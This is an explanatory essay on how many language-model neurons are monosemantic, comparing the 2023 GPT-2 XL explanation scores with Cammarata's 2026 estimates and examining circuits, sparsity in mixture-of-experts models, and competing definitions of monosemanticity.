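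Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of sampled cases. This is stronger evidence against superposition than it may seem. In the toy network with five neurons and ten features, every neuron helped to represent four features, so its output vector pushed toward all four whenever it fired. The network relied on a second neuron to pick out the right one. If language models worked like that, nearly every firing would add several unrelated concepts.

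The J-lens could miss some of them, though, because it describes a vector by the words it promotes. Information such as "this clause is passive" may affect later processing without favouring any particular word, so a neuron that added both this and "John" might appear to add only "John".

Even if the 1 percent figure is exactly right, it doesn't measure how many neurons have two functions. A gated neuron might promote "Denver" at its positive pole and "soup" at its negative pole. It has two functions, but it would never count as adding two concepts at once because it never promotes both in the same firing.

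The J-lens also can't show that a neuron's effect depends on context. In the invented Colorado example, the neuron contributes to "Springs" in one text and "warning" in another, but never to both at the same token. Because v and the averaged patterns are fixed, each pole of a neuron gets one list of words for all texts. To find effects that vary, researchers have to ablate the neuron in different texts and compare the results.

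Judging a neuron by its effects alone has a weakness. If only the direct effect counts, every firing with the same sign has the same effect, because it adds some multiple of the same vector. By that standard no neuron could have more than two meanings, not even the well-known one that fires on citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The standard is informative only when it includes what later layers do with the vector, which is much harder to trace.

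### Circuits made of neurons

If neurons were thoroughly mixed, a model might need very many of them for even a simple task. Arora and colleagues tested this with subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of four sentence templates, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, then tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

The model's score is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. A circuit is faithful if it preserves this difference when every unit outside the circuit is set to its average value. It is complete if ablating the circuit removes the difference. Suppose the full model has a difference of 4, and the model with all units at their averages has a difference of 0. A circuit that reaches 3.8 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.95. If the difference falls to 0.2 without the circuit, the completeness score is 0.05, where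 lower is better.

To choose the neurons, Arora and colleagues needed to estimate how much each one contributed. They used a method called RelP, which treats the model as linear around one input by holding certain quantities fixed, including the attention weights and the rescaling factors. A neuron's contribution is then:

contribution = (activation in sentence 1 − activation in sentence 2) × gradient

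The gradient is how much the score would change per unit of change in the activation. Gated neurons need a correction because their activation is the product of two factors, the Swish output and the up value. If these are 2.86 and 2, the activation is 5.72. Crediting each factor with its value times its gradient gives 5.72 twice, for a total of 11.44, double the real amount. RelP halves both credits, so they add up to 5.72.

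About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. With an older attribution method, circuits of SAE directions were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons, but RelP closed the gap. Neurons had apparently looked worse than SAE directions partly because researchers chose the neurons badly.

None of this requires each of the 200 neurons to have a single meaning. A neuron that fires on both plural subjects and HTTP requests would still work well in the agreement circuit, because none of the test sentences contains an HTTP request. The method also measures only differences between paired sentences, so anything a neuron does equally in both cancels out. A polysemantic neuron could belong to one small circuit for one task and another for an unrelated task.

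In another of their experiments, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer. That is good evidence about what the sets do, but a set can have a clear role even when its individual neurons don't, as Gurnee and colleagues found with combinations of polysemantic neurons in Pythia.

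### How many neurons a model uses at a time

Tigges and colleagues also measured sparsity, but on ordinary text instead of a single task. In a mixture-of-experts model, neurons are grouped into experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When they kept only the strongest 320 at each token, the loss rose by 2.9 percent. They did not change the model's shared expert, which runs on every token.

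All of these numbers come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), posted by a pseudonymous group on 28 November 2026, checked 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen of them are dense, meaning that they use all their neurons at every token. The study allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons the model had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed at each token was about 20 times as large.

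| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | about 1.6× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | about 1.5× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | about 1.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | about 1.2× |

The last column, calculated from the others, gives the fairest comparison between families because the Gemma models differ in size by a factor of 100 and the Granite models by a factor of only four. In every family, the number of neurons needed rises more slowly than the number of parameters.

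Part of the rise may come from the 2.9 percent limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute increase. A loss of 3 can increase by 0.087, but a loss of 2 can increase by only 0.058. The larger model therefore has to preserve its predictions more exactly, which probably takes more neurons.

These results don't directly measure how many meanings a neuron has, although the post's title suggests that they count against Cammarata. A larger model may use more neurons because it represents more detail, with one meaning for each neuron. The falling share doesn't show that neurons have fewer meanings either, since a model could use 5 percent of its neurons at every token and each of them could still fire for ten unrelated reasons. The rising number does make a model more work to interpret, because even with a perfect description of every neuron, somebody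 would have to make sense of 286,000 of them at each token.

The check also shows how much a sparsity figure depends on which neurons are counted and how they are ranked. The 320 neurons are 7.8 percent of the neurons in the chosen experts. With the shared expert included, the rule that Tigges and colleagues used keeps about 18 percent of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together instead of layer by layer lowers that share to 12 percent for the same rise in loss.

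#### What the router contributes

inneratom-ai found something else that may explain why neurons in mixture-of-experts models look clean. These neurons seem unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. But this holds only when one measures them on the tokens that the router sends to their expert. In two models, the researchers replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent cleanness in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens.

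This is like testing the "hereby" neuron only on contracts. If an expert receives only computer code, the strongest examples for its neurons will all be code, whatever else those neurons would respond to. But if the router never sends the expert anything else, the other triggers never occur when the model is running. Judged by what it does in the model, such a neuron is about code, even though its input weights alone wouldn't guarantee that.

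It is unclear whether any of this applies to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. inneratom-ai hasn't run the comparison on it, and says that the model's router depends much less on the token. No other researchers had replied to the post when it appeared. The group plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's estimate of 90 percent.

### The firings that a sparse model leaves out

A method that keeps only the strongest firings may discard the ones people disagree about. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depends more on stronger firings, which they can also describe more precisely. Stray firings are often weak, so a study of strong firings would tend to find cleaner neurons whether or not the weak firings have a function. thezvi's summary of Cammarata's claim includes "some use of low-level activations", so the essay doesn't seem to treat all weak firings as noise.

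The small rise in loss doesn't settle this, because it is an average. Suppose a weak firing matters at one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the loss at that token by 1. The average loss then rises by only 0.00001. For a model with a loss of 2, a rise of 2.9 percent is 0.058, so the model could have lost 5,800 separate functions of this kind.

Some evidence suggests that weak firings can have a function. The Goodfire paper has a subsection on "restoring reasoning with double-negative activations", which are the weak activations that result when the gate and up values are both negative. The heading implies that keeping only the strongest activations damaged the model's reasoning and that putting these weak ones back helped. Another example is the neuron for "again" that Gerstner and Schütze found in OLMo. Its pattern was clearest in its weak firings.

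"Weak" can also mean two things here. The rule of 320 compares a neuron's activation with those of other neurons in its layer at the same token, while the 97th and 3rd percentiles compare it with the same neuron's activations on other tokens. An activation of 1.5 could be one of the strongest in its layer at one token and fall outside the top 320 at the next. Both thresholds could exclude a frequent trigger if the neuron fires weakly on it, but they would probably keep a rare trigger, such as "hereby" in a contract, if the neuron fires strongly on it.

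Researchers could test the discarded firings by ablating only those and measuring the loss at the affected tokens and the tokens that follow, instead of averaging it over all text.

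## Why counts of monosemantic neurons disagree

In 2023, OpenAI found short explanations that worked for about 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had started that project, estimated that about 70 percent of the neurons in the same model have one main meaning. He estimated about 90 percent for Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model. thezvi, who thinks well of the work, points out that 1.7 percent versus 90 percent isn't an "apples-to-apples" comparison.

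| | 2023 project | 2026 re-examination | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Sample | All 307,200 | 500 at random | Preliminary audits |
| Judge | GPT-4, by predicting activations | Cammarata, with AI tools | Cammarata and colleagues, with newer tools |
| Criterion | Explanation captures over half the variance | One main meaning | One main job, small related offshoots allowed |
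| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90%; another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the criterion behind the 1.7 percent. GPT-4's explanation had to capture more than half of the variance in a neuron's activations. That threshold corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 between predicted and real activations, and 5,203 neurons passed it. The roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8 make up about 0.6 percent of the model's neurons. Cammarata calls the 1.7 percent the result of "our most generous measure".

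The 70 percent figure comes from Hindustan Times, which gives only "just one main meaning" as the criterion. The Qwen3-32B figures are in Cammarata's essay itself.

### The same network, counted twice

GPT-2 XL's weights haven't changed since 2023, so the network itself can't explain the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent. Chance can't explain it either, since a random sample of 500 neurons gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points. In such a sample, eight or nine neurons would meet the 2023 criterion, while Cammarata found one main meaning in about 350. The counts therefore differ by about 340 neurons, either because the descriptions improved or because Cammarata's criterion was easier to meet.

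The descriptions have probably improved. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was worse than people at explaining neurons, and today's models are much more capable.

But the criterion also changed a great deal. Suppose Canadian place names make up 1 percent of the text, and a neuron fires on them and nothing else. Its activation is 1 on 90 percent of the names and 8 on the rest. The description "Canadian place names" correctly predicts when the neuron fires, but it explains only about 39 percent of the variance because it doesn't predict which names produce the strong activations, so the neuron would fail the 2023 test but pass the 2026 one.

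A neuron with two unrelated meanings can also pass the 2023 test if one of them produces most of the variance in its activations or if the explanation lists both. The 1.7 percent is therefore the share of neurons whose activations GPT-4 could predict fairly well from a short phrase, not the share that are monosemantic.

Running the 2023 scoring on the new descriptions of the same 500 neurons would separate the two causes. The rise would come mostly from better descriptions if 250 of the 350 passed, and mostly from the easier criterion if only 20 did.

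The same-model comparison suggests, at least, that the 2023 figure badly underestimated how many neurons a patient reader can make sense of. It can't show that those neurons have no other meanings, or how often the same reader would find one main meaning where there is none. The annotators in the BERT study found patterns even in random directions. Repeating Cammarata's count blind, with random directions mixed in among the neurons, would show whether 70 percent is high. Even if 70 percent is exactly right, the other 30 percent of GPT-2 XL is about 92,000 neurons.

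### From 70 to 90 percent

The GPT-2 XL count and the Qwen3-32B audit differ in both network and unit. They may also differ in their rules for what counts as one meaning, so we can't attribute the 20-point difference to any one of these.

#### Poles

GPT-2's neurons have, in effect, only a positive pole, while the gated neurons in Qwen3-32B have two poles. If 10 percent of the poles on two-pole neurons lack a single main job, the share of neurons with one main job on each pole ranges from 80 percent, if those poles are all on different neurons, to 90 percent, if they are paired on the same neurons.

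However, a neuron's two functions may be unrelated. The invented "Denver" and "soup" neuron would count as two successes in the audit, although it would be polysemantic under most definitions. The 90 percent figure could in principle be correct even if no whole neuron in the network had a single meaning.

The pole is arguably still the fairer unit for a comparison with GPT-2, because a GPT-2 neuron can do little except add its output vector, and one pole of a gated neuron is limited to one direction in the same way. But the 90 percent figure counts poles, so repeating it as "90 percent of neurons" is misleading.

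#### Size

Cammarata, quoted by thezvi, says that bigger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. Qwen3-32B has about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, so size might explain much of the difference. But Qwen3-32B is also newer and has a different architecture and training data, and Cammarata thinks that architecture made a large difference in the image model InceptionV1.

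Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. These results do little to isolate the effect of size, because a figure that starts at 90 percent has little room to rise. A better test would apply the same rules to small and large models from one family, such as Qwen3.

#### Offshoots

The 90 percent includes neurons with one main pattern and small related offshoots, which Cammarata says are common. The neuron that fires on "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" could therefore count as having one main pattern with two offshoots, or it could belong with the 7 percent that have two related patterns, depending on how small an offshoot has to be.

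If a stricter judge counted an offshoot as a separate pattern for half of the poles in the 90 percent, the figure would fall to 45 percent, even if everyone agreed about when the neurons fire. Cammarata accepts that the number depends on choices like this. He gives the example of whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing.

#### Weak activations

Cammarata finds that neurons' weak firings are mostly on related material. If that is right, then as researchers include weak firings, they should count fewer neurons with exactly one job but about as many neurons they can understand.

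Researchers also have to choose how to define a "weak" activation. They can keep a fixed percentage of tokens with the strongest activations, or keep only activations above some fraction of the neuron's maximum. For the invented "hereby" neuron, the strongest 3 percent of the 10,000 tokens are 300 tokens, which include all 50 cases of "hereby" and 250 ordinary tokens in legal text. Keeping activations above half the maximum leaves 20 tokens, all of them "hereby" in legal text. The neuron seems to have a broad legal meaning under the first rule and to detect one word in one context under the second.

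Cammarata prefers not to standardise such rules across neurons, because he thinks each neuron's natural range of activation is worth respecting. That is sensible for understanding one neuron, but it is a problem for a count, because a judge who sets the range separately for each neuron can pick the one where it looks most monosemantic, perhaps without noticing.

Among the sets of neurons he has examined more closely, he reports that about 97 percent are "non-arbitrary mixtures" when only strong activations are considered, although the samples are small. This happens to equal the 90 percent plus the 7 percent with two related jobs. The figure measures how many neurons avoid arbitrary mixing, so it includes neurons with two related jobs, which a count of neurons with a single meaning would exclude.

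### What Nanda and Gao make of it

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Both objections affect how many neurons count as monosemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Leo Gao, who worked on the 2023 project with Cammarata, seems to have been similarly restrained. Evžen Wybitul, whom thezvi quotes, names him among the interpretability researchers who were saying the essay was "fine". That is second-hand and gives no reasons. OpenAI's list of contributions to the 2023 paper does credit Gao with first noticing that the explanations were too broad, and the same fault could inflate a count of neurons with one main job. ("Formal writing" was such a description for the "hereby" neuron.)

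Cammarata largely replies to the complaint about definitions by saying that the number doesn't matter much. He says he included it because early reviewers "felt unanchored" without one, and that it only broadly indicates the state of a network. He cares more about why a few meanings are grouped in one neuron. This concedes a good part of Nanda's point. If the grouped meanings still count as several, Nanda can agree with Cammarata about every neuron and still call many of them polysemantic.

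Cammarata also argues that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". In the passage thezvi quotes, he lists five reasons why a neuron might lack a good explanation: bad tools, bad explanations, bad learning, recursive generalization and superposition. Only the first two are about the observer. The other three are about what the network learned, and better tools wouldn't remove them.

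In their November paper, Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues are more careful and don't claim that every neuron has one meaning. Nanda's complaint about a loose definition applies less here, because they sort a neuron's firings by causes and effects that other researchers can check, even if those researchers would set a different similarity threshold.

Nanda also worries that a partial account of neurons can't guarantee a complete one, and I don't think the defenders have an adequate reply to this. Suppose a behaviour depends on 200 neurons, roughly the number in the circuit for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and researchers have a 97 percent chance of understanding each one. On average, they will fail to understand six. If the failures are independent, the chance of understanding all 200 is about 0.2 percent.

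Cammarata answers that the last few neurons should be easier to understand than the first, because a network is like a crossword, in which each solved word restricts the possible answers for its neighbours. That may well be true, but it is a reason to expect progress, not the guarantee Nanda was asking for. Cammarata himself calls it "highly speculative" that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs.

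### The text behind the count

All of these counts depend on the text that researchers run through the model. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* notes that any method based on activations has to start by choosing a dataset. Random text is hard to use because neurons fire rarely. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, five random excerpts of 64 tokens have about a 3 percent chance of containing any firing, so there is usually nothing to predict. The 2023 scores therefore relied partly on excerpts where the neuron fired strongly.

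*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), published four days after Goodfire's November paper, argues that the choice of text matters even more than this suggests. One of the original reasons for studying networks was to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had seen before, and descriptions that work on familiar text may not help much with that. The post proposes testing whether an explanation is more informative than reading the prompt.

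It asks what text Goodfire used, and lists several kinds on which it would like to see the methods tried:

- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated game whose full state is hidden
- random words and phrases strung together
- glitch tokens, such as "solidgoldmagikarp", which can make a model behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise late in training
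- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts.

The post reports no experiments, so it isn't evidence that neurons look worse on such text. But the BERT study found that the same entry followed different patterns in different collections, and OpenAI warned in 2023 that a high-scoring explanation may fail on text unlike the text used to produce it. Ordinary samples may also contain none of the text in question. If one document in a million contains a jailbreak, a random sample of 10,000 documents has about a 1 percent chance of including one.

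A neuron that fires on gibberish may be responding by accident, in a situation where the model has no useful computation to do, so it would be strange to stop counting it as monosemantic for that reason. A neuron that takes on a new role during a jailbreak is a much more serious exception, because safety researchers want to predict how the model behaves in that situation.

### Verdicts on the "hereby" neuron

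*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies five criteria that researchers use, often without distinguishing them. A unit may count as monosemantic because it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or can't be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet some of these criteria without meeting all of them.

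For example, the invented neuron fires at 1.0 on ordinary tokens in legal text, at 1.5 on "hereby" elsewhere and at 4.5 on "hereby" in legal text. The last column of this table replaces "hereby" with "avocado" and keeps all the numbers the same.

| Criterion | With "hereby" | With "avocado" |
|---|---|---|
| "Legal text" captures over half the variance | Yes (67%) | Yes (67%) |
| Main pattern, with only related offshoots | Yes | No |
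| Fires on all legal text and nothing else | No | No |
| A short description covers every firing | Yes | Yes |
| One pattern above half the maximum activation | Yes: "hereby" in legal text | Yes: "avocado" in legal text |
| Same cause for every firing | No | No |
| Same effect for every firing | Probably | Probably not |

The two versions get different verdicts only in the rows where someone must judge whether the triggers are related or check what effect the firing has.

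Even the first row depends on how the excerpts are sampled. With excerpts chosen as in the 2023 project, "legal text" explains only 45 percent of the variance, and the neuron passes the test with the description "hereby" instead.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that only two criteria determine whether a unit is monosemantic. The unit must correspond to a single variable that has a causal role in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria either give inconclusive evidence or describe qualities that make a unit easier for people to understand.

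By this standard, the neuron with "hereby" could be monosemantic if the variable is something like "formal wording is likely to come next". Splitting it into a legal-context part and a "hereby" part would better explain how strongly the neuron fires, but not its effect on the next word, so the split makes sense for someone who needs that level of detail. The standard makes the disagreement easier to see, but someone still has to choose the level of detail.

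### Which criterion for which purpose

"One main job" is a reasonable criterion for summarising a neuron, because a person browsing thousands of neurons needs a short label and can tolerate some exceptions. It helps to state how much the label leaves out. "Legal text" is a good label for the "hereby" neuron because it accounts for 93 percent of the neuron's total activation, while "the word 'hereby'" accounts for only 22 percent.

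For predicting when a neuron will fire, it hardly matters whether its triggers are related. "Legal text or 'avocado'" is a good description if it is accurate. Researchers should measure false alarms and missed firings, at weak as well as strong activations, on the kind of text for which they need predictions. Despite its sampling problems, the 2023 score comes closer to this than Cammarata's judgement does.

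Researchers who edit a model by changing a neuron need to know what that neuron affects. Suppose a developer sets the "hereby" neuron to zero to make a model worse at drafting contracts. This will also change how the model handles "hereby" in a wedding speech or "avocado" in a recipe. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that even a high-scoring description of a neuron is a poor guide to such effects. The developer should ablate the neuron and measure the damage on both legal and other text.

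An audit that counts a gated neuron's two poles separately can also make setting the neuron to zero look safer than it is, because that edit removes both poles. If only one pole has the unwanted function, the developer could block only activations of that sign.

None of the three counts is designed to rule out a hidden second function. A single trigger in rare text would count as one, but a neuron with such a trigger could still pass both the variance threshold and the "one main job" rule. Researchers have to look for exceptions deliberately. They could ask an AI agent to write text that makes the neuron fire but doesn't fit its description, and then ablate the neuron on that text. For a neuron in the first layer, they can also compute the token term for every token in the vocabulary, which would reveal "avocado" without running any text. This doesn't work in later layers, because token and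 context are already mixed there.

A search that finds no firing outside a neuron's description can still put an upper limit on how often such firing is likely to occur. If researchers check a random sample of three million tokens and find none, they can be about 95 percent confident that it occurs on fewer than one token in a million. That limit applies only to the kind of text they sampled, and it does not cover what the neuron might do in combination with others.
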